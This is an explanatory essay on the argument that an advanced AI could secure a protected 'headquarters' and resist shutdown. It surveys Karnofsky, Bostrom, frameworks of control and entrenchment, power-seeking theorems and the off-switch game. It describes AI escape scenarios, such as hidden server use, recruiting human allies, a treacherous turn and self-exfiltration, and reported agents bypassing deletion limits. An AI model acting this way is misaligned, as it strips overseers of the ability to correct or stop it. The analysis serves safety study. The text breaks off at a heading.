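# Catastrophic risk from an advanced AI that secures a headquarters and resists shutdown

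## Where the "AI headquarters" argument comes from and what it claims

The "AI headquarters" argument describes how an AI acting against human wishes might survive people's attempts to switch it off. Holden Karnofsky, who spent much of his career on ways of helping people in low-income countries before he turned to AI, set it out in 2022 on his blog, Cold Takes. The argument addresses the question of why people couldn't simply turn off the machines running a harmful AI, given that they own the machines and pay for the electricity.

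Karnofsky replies, roughly, that a capable AI could spot this weakness as easily as anyone else and look for somewhere to run where nobody could shut it down. He called such a place an "AI headquarters". A plainer name is a secure base, meaning computers, property or an organisation from which an AI can keep operating even when the people entitled to stop it want to.

### What there is to switch off

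A trained AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called weights. The developer's computers adjust the weights repeatedly during training, and afterwards the weights largely determine how the model responds to a given input. Running the model means loading the weights onto a computer and doing a great deal of arithmetic with them. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can therefore run one copy or a thousand at the same time, and stopping one copy leaves the rest running.

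Most of the hardware for large models is in data centres, which are large collections of networked, powerful servers that people use remotely. Renting time on these servers doesn't generally require anyone to show up in person, a detail that matters to Karnofsky. Many AI models now work as agents, meaning that someone has set them up to complete a task by taking many steps on their own with software tools. An agent can mislead its reader, as a chatbot that only answers questions can, but it can also write and run programs, send emails and, if its user has authorised payments, spend money.

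An AI is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that being misaligned is different from being out of control, because good enough safeguards might keep a misaligned system in check.

When Karnofsky says an AI "aims" at something, he is describing how it chooses actions, without implying that it has feelings. His example, in the follow-up essay *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* (2022), is the chess computer Deep Blue, which aims at checkmate in the sense that it works out where each possible move might lead and picks the moves that fit a plan ending in checkmate. In the same sense, an AI "wants" to avoid shutdown if its choices favour actions that keep it running.

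People use the phrase "loss of control" for everything from a misbehaving chatbot to the end of the world, and researchers have not agreed on a definition. Uuk and colleagues count it as loss of control when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what a system does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts with advice from nominees of over 30 countries and intergovernmental bodies, gives a narrower definition that fits the headquarters argument better. It defines loss of control as a situation in which nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems any longer, and getting control back would be "extremely costly or impossible". A present-day system that produces something its user didn't ask for is far from meeting this definition. Experts disagree sharply about whether loss of control in this sense will ever happen.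 Some find human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases its scheme on the difference between cases where regaining control is "extremely costly" and cases where it is "impossible". In the first, governments need plans for containing the AI and then getting rid of it. In the second, a response plan is useless, so people must do whatever they can beforehand. An AI with a secure base could fall into either category, depending on how strong the base had become by the time anyone moved against it.

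People can also lose control more slowly, by handing one decision after another to AI, out of trust or because their competitors are doing it, until nobody can oversee the result. Uuk and colleagues call this passive loss of control, as does the international report. The headquarters argument is about active loss of control, in which AI systems work against human oversight.

### Karnofsky's essay

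In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Karnofsky uses "defeat" literally, to mean that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everybody. He sets aside milder harms, such as subtle manipulation, and the question of why any AI would try to defeat humanity. He asks the reader to suppose that, "for some weird reason", people keep designing AIs that coordinate with one another to overthrow humanity, and to consider what would happen.

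The essay starts by assuming that the AIs have roughly human skills and that they act together. Karnofsky's AIs have no bodies, but they can do more or less any intellectual task that a person could do working remotely from a computer. He assumes they are as skilled as well-paid scientists, software engineers and financial traders, but no more than that. He says little about how they would work together, except in a footnote saying that there seem to be many options, such as opening email accounts and writing to each other.

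Karnofsky argues that AIs of merely human ability would be dangerous because there could be so many of them. Training a model takes far more computing than running it, so he estimates that the machines that trained the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies for a year. He compares them to a huge and fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He thinks most people would find that worrying, even though the attackers could never set foot on Earth.

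He considers the objection that these AIs would be "virtual", so people could unplug the servers once trouble began. He grants that this would make things harder for the AIs, but thinks a large population of them would likely find some way to make itself safe from shutdown, and could then gather enough resources to overpower everyone else. An appendix, which he calls "necessarily speculative", gives examples of how that might happen. More broadly, he claims that people shouldn't count on switching off servers, or any other particular method, to stop a large, coordinated population of AIs.

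Karnofsky deliberately put off the question of motive. He argues that we don't usually keep things around that could end civilisation if they tried to, so anyone proposing to build such a thing should have to explain why it *wouldn't* be dangerous. (He adds in a footnote that this presupposes some of his earlier claims, such as that AI able to do most of the work of advancing science could arrive this century.) He explains why an AI might turn against people in the follow-up essay, where he argues that training by trial and error could leave powerful AIs with aims that nobody intended, and that avoiding being turned off helps with almost any such aim.

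### The older case from superintelligence

The worry that a dangerous AI would be hard to switch off predates Karnofsky, who describes his main point as unoriginal. The best-known earlier version is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). An interviewer for the blog of Bostrom's publisher, Oxford University Press, asked him whether people could just pull the plug. He replied that even systems with no will of their own, such as the internet, can be hard to switch off, and that a superintelligent agent on the loose would presumably anticipate the attempt.

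That last point carries most of the weight in Bostrom's version. He lists six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI bent on taking over. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, gives them as improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. The bar for each is very high, since an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilisation can do put together. Bostrom's takeover story then runs through four phases:

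- Researchers build a "seed" AI, which becomes more and more helpful in improving itself.
- The AI takes over as the main force behind its own improvement, and its abilities shoot up.
- It prepares in secret, pretending to be cooperative and escaping from human control if it needs to.
- It carries out its plan in the open, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition.

Bostrom calls the shift from seeming cooperation to open attack the "treacherous turn". In the book passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he describes an AI that behaves well while it is weak, and better still as it gets smarter, until it is strong enough to strike without warning. If by then it has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to overcome all opposition, any attempt to stop it will fail. The off-switch is a fairly small obstacle in this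 story, because an AI that can out-plan and out-hack all of humanity has presumably found a way around it before anyone tries to use it.

Karnofsky doesn't reject Bostrom's argument, and he expects many readers to find it convincing already, but he doesn't want the case for danger to depend on superintelligence. Without it, AIs would find it much harder to avoid being shut down. They would be about as clever as the people trying to stop them, so they couldn't rely on outwitting everybody. If their machines were in a few known places, people could turn them off. This is why a protected place to run, one detail among many in Bostrom's story, becomes a separate stage in Karnofsky's.

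The change also lets Karnofsky leave open how much power intelligence brings. The reading-group guide quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who complained in a review that Bostrom assumes a large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom thinks a supercomputer would be to a man as a man is to a mouse, but Davis asked whether it might be more like an elephant and a mouse. Karnofsky's argument instead requires a great many AIs, or at least the means of making them, and it requires them to work toward the same goal.

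### The five premises

Karnofsky didn't number the steps of his argument, but they come to five.

1. **Some AIs want to avoid shutdown.** "Want" has the thin sense it has for a chess computer. The first essay assumes this premise and the second argues for it.
2. **They are vulnerable while their servers are few and known.** If it became obvious that AIs were trying to defeat humanity, people could attack or shut down the few areas where most of the servers are, and so cut the number of AIs drastically.
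3. **They can obtain a base.** It might be property that human allies hold on the AIs' behalf, a company's own servers with the company none the wiser, or territory under the protection of weapons or a friendly government.
4. **They can hold it.** People don't notice the base, or can't reach it, or hesitate to attack it for the sort of reason that makes large countries hesitate to attack many small ones.
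5. **From it they can grow strong enough to cause catastrophe.** The catastrophe Karnofsky has in mind is the defeat of everyone. A lesser disaster would presumably take less strength.

The argument can fail at several points. An AI with no tendency to resist shutdown would not seek a base. One that does seek a base may not get one, may get one and lose it, or may keep it for years but remain too weak to do much harm. The vulnerability described in the second premise has a different role, because it is the reason the AIs need a base. If AIs hostile to people already ran in so many places that nobody could find them all, they would not be vulnerable in this way, and they would have most of what a base provides without trying to acquire one.

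The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the problem differently, into abilities that could undermine human control, a propensity to use them, and a setting that gives the AI the opportunity. Premise 1 is about propensity, and the later premises are mostly about ability. Opportunity comes in chiefly with the third premise, since an AI with access to cloud computing has chances to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks. The report lists persistence among the relevant abilities. This is the ability to keep operating despite attempts to shut the system down, whether by copying its weights to new hardware or by deterring the people trying to regain control. Karnofsky's AIs would want a headquarters for a similar purpose.

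### A world full of AIs, and a world with very few

Karnofsky tells the story twice, because he thinks the danger arises whether people build AIs freely or hold back.

Karnofsky regards the first version as the default. The company that develops human-level AI starts running hundreds of millions of copies because doing so is profitable. Some of them look for ways to run still more copies on the same hardware, and others develop trading strategies and new technologies. Over time, AIs spread through the economy, helping to make high-level decisions in companies and perhaps operating cars, robots and military drones (though the risk doesn't strictly depend on this last step). The AIs mostly behave well. People occasionally catch one trying to steal, lie or exploit a security hole, but nobody stops using AI because of this. Karnofsky compares the situation to the run-up to a civil war or revolution,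 when people who want to overthrow the government avoid isolated, doomed attacks and wait until they can act together.

In this scenario, people have already done most of what the AIs need by making them numerous and putting them everywhere. But most of the AIs still run on machines that people can switch off, so they need one or more headquarters, which Karnofsky describes as property under their control where they can safely run servers and factories, do research, make plans and build robots and weapons. The AIs there can then expand the base by earning money and buying more property and computing power. When the base is strong enough to attack, AIs elsewhere join in. People could shut down the ones they caught, but they would then struggle to get any use out of their own servers and robots, making it easier for the AIs at the headquarters to gain more resources than people have.

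In the second version, people cautiously restrict human-level AI to a tiny portion of the world's computing power, so there is no large population of AIs waiting for a chance to act. Karnofsky thinks this world is in many ways *more* dangerous, because anyone who can buy or rent enough of the remaining computers can create a large number of AIs, whose earnings and research make it possible to create more. He borrows the researcher Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks" to describe this situation. A single AI could be the spark. It would break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit a few human allies, make money, and acquire more server space until those allies were running a huge number of AIs. It would have little competition for the space, since hardly any other AIs would be using it.

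In the sparse world, a single AI gets free first and AIs become numerous afterwards, whereas in the crowded world they exist in great numbers before they have anywhere safe to run. The early stages could also be very hard to notice. Karnofsky suggests that the whole operation might look to an outsider like a group of people renting servers to run quantitative trading strategies.

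## What counts as an AI with a secure base

A group of people renting servers to run trading strategies could be an ordinary hedge fund, or it could be a front for an AI that has got away from its developer. Both would have computers, income and staff. They differ in who decides what the computers do, and in what would happen if somebody with the authority to close the operation tried to close it. A working definition of a secure base has three conditions:

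1. *Control.* An AI, or a group of AIs acting together, decides what some set of computers does, and its choices prevail when they conflict with those of the people who are supposed to be in charge of the machines.
2. *Protection.* People who are entitled to switch the AI off, and who want to (or would if they knew about it), can't do so at an acceptable cost.
3. *Duration.* The arrangement outlasts the ordinary events that end most unauthorised uses of computers, such as a security audit or an unpaid bill.

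None of these conditions concerns motive, so an AI could have a secure base without intending any harm.

Control requires more than making decisions that nobody checks, which many programs already do. A trading program may place thousands of orders a day without human approval, but its owner still has control because the owner can change its instructions and the program will follow the new ones.

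Whether an AI is protected depends on who is entitled to stop it. Usually that means the company that developed it, the owner of the hardware, and any court or regulator with jurisdiction over them. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, defines loss of control in its *Q&A* (2026) as models straying so far from "authorized constraints" that a human operator can no longer prevent or constrain bad outcomes. This definition is too narrow for a secure base because it mentions only the operator, and Karnofsky's AIs might have operators who are on their side.

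Gruetzemacher suggests that drastic measures, such as cutting off networks or power, become justified once the AI is doing about as much damage as the measures would do. If officials follow this rule, an AI gains protection by seeming harmless. Officials might black out a region to stop an AI that was killing people, but they wouldn't do it to stop one on the same power grid that seemed only to be making money. An AI's protection therefore depends partly on what people believe about it, and it can lose that protection suddenly even if nothing changes on its servers.

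A base differs from an incident in how long it lasts. Similarly, *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI models, reserves the term "loss of control" for cases where people can't steer the system away from bad outcomes, and doesn't use it for single instances of unsanctioned behaviour in controlled settings.

A scheme from Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, gives persistence more weight. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) sorts cases by how badly they affect people and how hard the consequences are to interrupt. As Uuk and colleagues summarise it, a "deviation" is mild and easy to interrupt, "bounded" loss of control is severe but easy to interrupt, and "strict" loss of control is severe and hard to interrupt. The scheme has no name for cases that are mild but hard to interrupt, which is probably how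 a secure base would begin. For example, AIs trading quietly from rented servers might not hurt anyone for years.

### Secrecy, cost and impossibility

An AI could be protected because nobody knows it is there, because people would lose too much by stopping it, or because stopping it is physically impossible.

If an AI is protected only by secrecy, an engineer who found it running unauthorised on a company's servers could perhaps end it with one command, but nobody will try until someone finds it. It's debatable whether this is loss of control under the international report's definition, since regaining control might be easy. The AI can still have a secure base, because one of Karnofsky's examples is an AI running on a company's servers without the company realising.

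*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) treats hiding and resisting as one factor, "monitoring evasion", which covers whether a model can keep up its behaviour despite both monitoring and intervention. For a secure base, they are worth separating because they fail in different ways. Secrecy can fail within hours. If the AI is protected by the harm that shutting it down would cause, that protection tends to weaken more slowly, for instance as people build backup systems that let them manage without the AI, though it can also fail quickly if people become frightened enough to accept the harm.

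Shutting down an AI would probably rarely be strictly impossible, since people can destroy almost any building they can find. The AI would need physical defences that nobody could overcome, or more copies than anyone could trace. Gruetzemacher notes that even this would not always lead to extinction, and that people might instead survive but be marginalised indefinitely. Gruetzemacher also thinks that preparation can make shutdown possible in some cases where it otherwise wouldn't be, though only with extreme sacrifices. For example, power plants could keep physical shutdown controls that no cyberattack can bypass.

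An AI might rely on more than one of these at different times. It could start out hidden and be discovered only after many businesses had come to depend on it, when discovery would matter much less.

### Situations that resemble a secure base

A *rogue deployment* is a set of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Gruetzemacher gives an example in which an agent in a data centre creates and spreads malicious software until somebody detects it. Its operators then terminate that copy and use tighter security if they test the model again. The agent controls some computing power, protected by secrecy, but only until it is detected. A rogue deployment might grow into a secure base, but it would still have to do most of the work of getting one.

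A *swarm* of weak, self-copying agents is harder to classify. It could last for years, and removing all of it might be impractical, even though each laptop's owner could wipe their own machine. Whether it has a base depends on whether the agents act together. If each one merely keeps itself running, no AI decides what the whole collection of computers does, so the swarm doesn't have a base. If the agents can pool their machines for a common project, the swarm meets all three conditions.

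People might also come to depend on AI without any AI trying to bring this about, and that dependence could be as permanent as a takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they needed people to take part. If machines become the more competitive choice for most work and decisions, that need goes away, and anyone who keeps using people risks losing out to those who don't. These pressures also reinforce one another. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on political influence, which makes it harder to use politics to protect the workers.

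But this scenario doesn't require any AI to have a secure base. Each organisation could still redirect or switch off its own systems, but none can do so alone without doing itself too much harm. This protects the systems and keeps them running without giving them control.

Finally, people might seize power using AI that obeys them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes three ways advanced AI could make this easier. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, so they would need fewer people's cooperation. Someone running an AI company could build secret loyalties into its AI, which would pass them on to the systems it helped design. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it for planning, hacking and weapons research. Such a regime and its computers might be extremely hard to remove, but the people at the top would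 still decide what the computers did, so the base would belong to them rather than to the AI. Others could therefore try to persuade, bribe or arrest the rulers, who would also eventually die (although Forethought worries that they could use AI to keep pursuing their goals long afterwards).

### Capability and entrenchment

Gruetzemacher sorts cases of AI deliberately undermining human control on a two-by-two grid of strategic capability and entrenchment. For Gruetzemacher, entrenchment means how deeply the AI is embedded in critical infrastructure. More broadly, it means how difficult or damaging it has become to remove an AI because of where it runs, what it controls or who depends on it.

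| | Low entrenchment | High entrenchment |
|---|---|---|
| **High capability** | Newly escaped system, still exposed | Entrenched rogue AI |
| **Low capability** | Nuisance | Dispersed swarm |

A "nuisance rogue" behaves in a hostile way, for instance by resisting shutdown, and could do significant harm, but it lacks the skills or access to be hard to contain. The nearest real examples are probably in *Scheming in the wild*, by Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026). They searched more than 183,000 transcripts of conversations with AI systems that users had posted on X, and found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 that involved scheming (the covert pursuit of misaligned goals) or related behaviour. In some, coding agents got around restrictions on deleting files, and users lost important work. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming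 rose 1.7-fold, so more discussion of it doesn't easily explain the increase. None of the incidents was catastrophic. Many wouldn't even meet Gruetzemacher's definition of a nuisance rogue, because the count includes behaviour that was misaligned but not covert, and an agent that deletes the wrong files isn't necessarily trying to escape control.

A newly escaped AI is in what Gruetzemacher calls the "self-exfiltration window". It is highly capable and has recently begun to operate independently, but it still depends on computers and networks that people can identify, and it has no backups elsewhere. In Karnofsky's terms, it doesn't yet have a headquarters. Gruetzemacher expects this phase to be short and urgent.

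The dispersed swarm consists of modestly capable agents spread over cloud servers and consumer devices. They copy themselves and adapt, and there are so many that people would struggle to eradicate them all.

An entrenched rogue AI combines both dangers, and this category contains the clearest examples of a secure base. Such an AI may own money or physical assets, and it prepares in advance for attempts to contain it. Gruetzemacher identifies it with the worst case in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith argues from six premises that building agents much more intelligent than people could end in existential catastrophe, because agents with the wrong objectives would plausibly have reasons to seek power over humans.

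The grid is useful mainly because it separates how clever an AI is from how hard it is to remove. Gruetzemacher uses it to match each situation to one of a series of escalating responses, from closer monitoring to shutting down critical infrastructure. One problem with using the grid to define a secure base is that an AI can be entrenched for different reasons. A swarm is entrenched because it is in so many places, although people could wipe any one device with little loss to themselves. An AI that runs a power grid might be in only one place, and be entrenched because people need the electricity.

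The other problem is that Gruetzemacher's framework leaves out detection. It puts a capable AI that the authorities are hunting in the same cell as one that nobody has noticed, provided that both run on a few rented servers, even though the second may well be much safer from shutdown. A separate grid for accidental loss of control replaces capability with how fast events move and how tightly systems depend on one another. That grid includes "slow capture", Gruetzemacher's name for the years-long slide into dependence.

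### Misalignment, corrigibility and empowerment

The grid describes the strength of an AI's position, on the assumption that the AI is hostile. Whittlestone and Hobbs (2026), of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, also consider the AI's disposition. Gruetzemacher summarises their conditions for loss of control as misalignment, corrigibility and empowerment. An AI is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down, so the dangerous condition is a lack of corrigibility. Empowerment, in its ordinary sense, is having the means to affect what happens.

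A secure base is a kind of empowerment, which helps explain why having one isn't enough for a disaster. If a misaligned AI accepts correction, people have a chance to fix it, however strong its position. An AI with no power can refuse correction without much consequence. An AI that resists shutdown but has exactly the aims its developers intended might do no harm, although relying on that would be reckless, because nobody could correct the AI if the developers had misjudged its aims.

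*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* divides the risk similarly, into misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion, drawing on theories of how harmful behaviour arises in people. Monitoring evasion differs slightly from a lack of corrigibility, since an AI could openly refuse to shut down without trying to hide. The paper lists five kinds of misaligned motive: curiosity that goes beyond what people have authorised, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouritism towards AI, and seeking approval at the expense of truth. Self-preservation and power-seeking lead most directly to a base, while a model that flatters its users can do damage without a safe place to run.

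The paper splits the risk into parts because they are easier to measure than the whole, which seems sensible. However, the danger lies in the combination, and measuring each part doesn't show how the parts work together. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own assessment, which rates eight properties one at a time.

### Hard cases

Suppose a company owns a very profitable AI and refuses to switch it off. If the company still directs the AI, the AI lacks control. If the company has stopped directing it and couldn't get its way in a disagreement about what the computers should do, the AI has control. The AI doesn't have protection just because the company wants to keep profiting from it, since any lucrative software would then qualify. A regulator could order the company to stop, and in most countries the police could enforce the order. The AI would have protection only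 if the company could defy the authorities, or if so many other people relied on the AI that the authorities backed down. It has duration if that protection would last a long time.

A model doesn't have a secure base just because anyone can download its weights. Once thousands of people have saved the file, nobody can recall it, and it may be around for decades, so the file has protection and duration. The model still lacks control, because the file does nothing until somebody runs it, and that person normally chooses the task and can close the program. Such a model could acquire a base if one of its copies took over some computers, but destroying that base would not remove the downloaded weights.

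A hidden process that would end as soon as anyone noticed it could have a secure base, depending on how long it could stay hidden. It controls the computing it uses, and secrecy protects it. If the next routine audit would expose it, it is a rogue deployment that nobody has caught yet. If it could stay hidden through years of audits and staff changes, it would meet all three conditions, though its base would be fragile.

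An AI might run a firm lawfully and accept being shut down. If it has the final say over the firm's computers, it has control in day-to-day business, but it gives way when the owners or a court tell it to stop, so its choices don't prevail in the conflict that matters most. Normally it lacks protection as well. But if the firm supplies a country's electricity, stopping the AI might do too much harm even though it would cooperate, and the conditions of protection and duration would both be met. This is a case of dependence, and it is still a reason for concern because people would be relying on the AI to keep cooperating. According to British guidance for regulators, quoted by the House of Lords Library, being able to intervene in an AI's operations is vital "irrespective of a system's safety and level of autonomy".

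The hardest case is an AI protected by a government that believes it is in charge. The AI's original developer, perhaps in another country, can't reach it, and that protection may last as long as the government does. Whether the AI also has control depends on what would happen if the government ordered it to stop. The base is the government's if the AI would obey, but if it would refuse and get away with it, then it has had a secure base all along, guarded by officials who thought they were using it. Forethought raises a version of this possibility, in which people stage a successful coup with AI systems that only pretend to be loyal and later take power for themselves. Until somebody gives an order that the AI isn't willing to follow, the two situations could look the same to outsiders and to the government.

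## Why an AI might resist being shut down

According to the usual explanation, an AI might resist being shut down even without a survival instinct, because staying switched on helps with nearly anything else it might be trying to do.

### The argument from instrumental goals

Stephen Omohundro made the first well-known version of the argument in a 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) explains that he started from microeconomics rather than guesses about machine psychology. He argued that a rational system with almost any goal would develop the same few sub-goals: to become more efficient, protect its goal from changes, get more resources, and avoid destruction or shutdown. Bostrom later generalised this into the "instrumental convergence thesis", in which an instrumental goal is one an agent seeks because it helps with almost any further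 aim. He also argued that intelligence and final goals are largely independent, so a very capable system could have a trivial goal and still seek all of these sub-goals.

Applied to shutdown, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. An AI chooses its actions according to how well they serve some goal.
2. For most goals, it will achieve more if it is still running.
3. A capable enough AI can work this out.
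4. If people might switch it off, and it can stop them at little cost, then stopping them serves its goal.
5. So it will try to stop them, unless something else it cares about outweighs the benefit.

Stuart Russell sums up why an AI might resist being shut down as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", a line repeated in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). The same reasoning can lead an AI to secure a base, since if it expects people to keep trying to switch it off, it would have a better chance of achieving its goal somewhere they can't reach.

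Most of the disagreement is about the "unless" in step 5. The argument shows that an AI with a goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, but the AI might not act on that reason, just as people have reasons to do many things they never do.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to formalize the argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves step by step between states and collects a reward in each. A reward function, which assigns a number to every state, represents the agent's goal.

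They define the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many possible goals:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect from state *s* onwards, *R*(*s*) is the reward for already being there, γ measures how much the agent values later rewards, and E is the average over goals. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is off can only get the reward of that state, which averages 1/2. An agent that can stay where it is or move permanently to one other state can choose the better of two rewards, which averages 2/3. The second agent has more power in this sense because it has more options.

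Turner and colleagues prove a theorem by counting reward functions, and conclude that in many environments the best strategy for most of them avoids shutdown. For example, suppose a machine can end up in any of ten states and stay there, and one of the ten is "off". If ten different rewards are assigned to the states in every possible order, "off" gets the highest reward in a tenth of the cases. In the other nine-tenths, an agent maximizes its long-run average reward by staying on.

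The result depends on strong assumptions. The agent must behave optimally, which real AI systems rarely do in complicated environments. The number of states must be finite, and the agent must be able to see which state it is in. "Most" means most shuffles, with each counted equally, but developers don't pick goals by shuffling numbers. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that it may be hard to specify a goal that avoids bad power-seeking even when developers try to. Their further claim that such agents would gather resources at everyone else's expense is a conjecture.

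Turner has since become much more critical of this work. In 2023 he added a note to his blog post on the result, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, saying that its narrow technical claims are correct but that the post is "practically irrelevant to alignment", partly because it gives an unrealistic picture of what rewards do in training. Turner and Tadepalli's follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), drops the assumption of optimal behaviour. It covers a range of decision-makers, including ones that learn from experience, and finds that power-seeking tendencies arise when a decision-maker is "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing its goal easily redirects it to different outcomes.

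### Objections from Thorstad and Gallow

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks these arguments show much less than people suppose. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates the claim that power would be useful to agents with many different goals from the claim that they would pursue it. Money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe needs the even stronger claim that AIs would want power so badly that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

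Thorstad also objects to predicting an agent's behaviour by counting states. Suppose we replace the single "off" state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. If we accept that prediction, we can easily fix the problem of shutdown resistance by teaching AIs about Dreamland. If we reject it because a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland is much the same as being off, we have given up on counting states as a way to predict behaviour. This seems right as a criticism of the original theorem.

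According to Thorstad's summary, another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, agrees that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but points out that disempowering people could close options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Gallow argues that nobody can show that AIs will seek power in a worrying sense without making substantive assumptions about their goals.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to fill part of this gap by accounting for training. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training, and show that in some unfamiliar situations most of those functions favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that training teaches more than this assumption allows. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if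 it has never come across one.

Thornley (2024) proves in *The Shutdown Problem* that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must give up something else they value. One condition is that the agent cares about tampering with the button only for its effects. Thorstad replies that his dog would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but drops it when told to. An AI might similarly prefer to keep running but still stop on request, either because it cares about doing what people ask or because the request is a sign that something is going badly wrong. Thornley argues that it would be difficult to train an AI to be averse to tampering, but Thorstad thinks this matters only if the AI is otherwise disposed to cause disasters and ignore people who tell it to stop.

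Thorstad's argument depends on AIs learning roughly decent values. To show that they already do, he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused. But a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what an agent will do when it has tools and an unfinished job.

Thorstad also makes a concession that matters for Karnofsky's first premise. He doesn't expect critics to deny that, without substantial intervention, some leading future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations. He disputes that they would do so when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. But an AI could start acquiring a secure base long before that point, when nobody has told it that anything terrible will happen if it carries on.

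### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised the off-switch game to study when an AI would have an incentive to leave its off-switch alone. The game centres on the idea that a request to stop is useful information. A robot considering an action has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the person in charge. It can announce its plan and wait for the person to either allow the action or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the person, but it isn't sure what that is.

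Say the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Then the robot compares:

- **Acting at once:** 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- **Deferring to someone who always judges rightly:** 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad.

Deferring is better by 4, so the robot has no reason to disable the switch. Suppose instead that the person makes the wrong call with probability *e*. A good action then goes ahead with probability 1 − *e*, which contributes 6(1 − *e*), and a bad one goes ahead with probability *e*, which subtracts 4*e*. Deferring is now worth 6 − 10*e*, which is more than the 2 from acting without asking only if *e* is below 0.4. A robot that estimates a higher error rate than that will act without asking.

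The 0.4 follows from a general rule. If the robot thinks the action is good with probability *p*, where *p* is at least a half, acting is worth 20*p* − 10, and deferring to a person who errs with probability *e* is worth 10*p* − 10*e*. Deferring is worth more only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*, meaning the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that is 99% sure will defer only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time.

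A robot that is certain an action is good gains nothing by deferring to anyone. If acting is worth 10, deferring to a perfect judge is also worth 10, and deferring to anyone else is worth less because that person might wrongly stop the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this more generally and conclude that developers should build AIs that are uncertain about their objectives. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a setting where the robot must learn what a person wants from what they communicate. If the person isn't fully rational, the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

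In some cases we wouldn't want the robot to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. Their main model is also more forgiving than the one above, because people in it make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) also considers robots that can't always trust people to be rational.

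However, a robot that is too unsure of what people want is not much use to them, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot has to choose from. In the game, the robot can also learn about its objective only by seeing whether the person presses the switch. If it had other ways to learn, it might do better to disable the switch, find out what it needed to know, and then decide for itself.

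The game's biggest limitation is that it assumes the robot wants to serve the person's interests from the start. An AI with an unrelated aim can't learn from the person's decision whether an action serves that aim. To such an AI, the switch is only a random event that might stop it, and it has every reason to protect itself. The game therefore doesn't help much with an AI that is already misaligned.

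Another proposal tries to remove the incentive to resist shutdown without relying on the AI to share human goals. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. In a simple grid game where agents collect coins, the trained agents choose randomly between extending the game and letting it end, and collect as many coins as they can either way. Thorstad objects that this sacrifices performance, because an agent that could get far more coins by playing longer will often let the game end.

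### Experiments on shutdown

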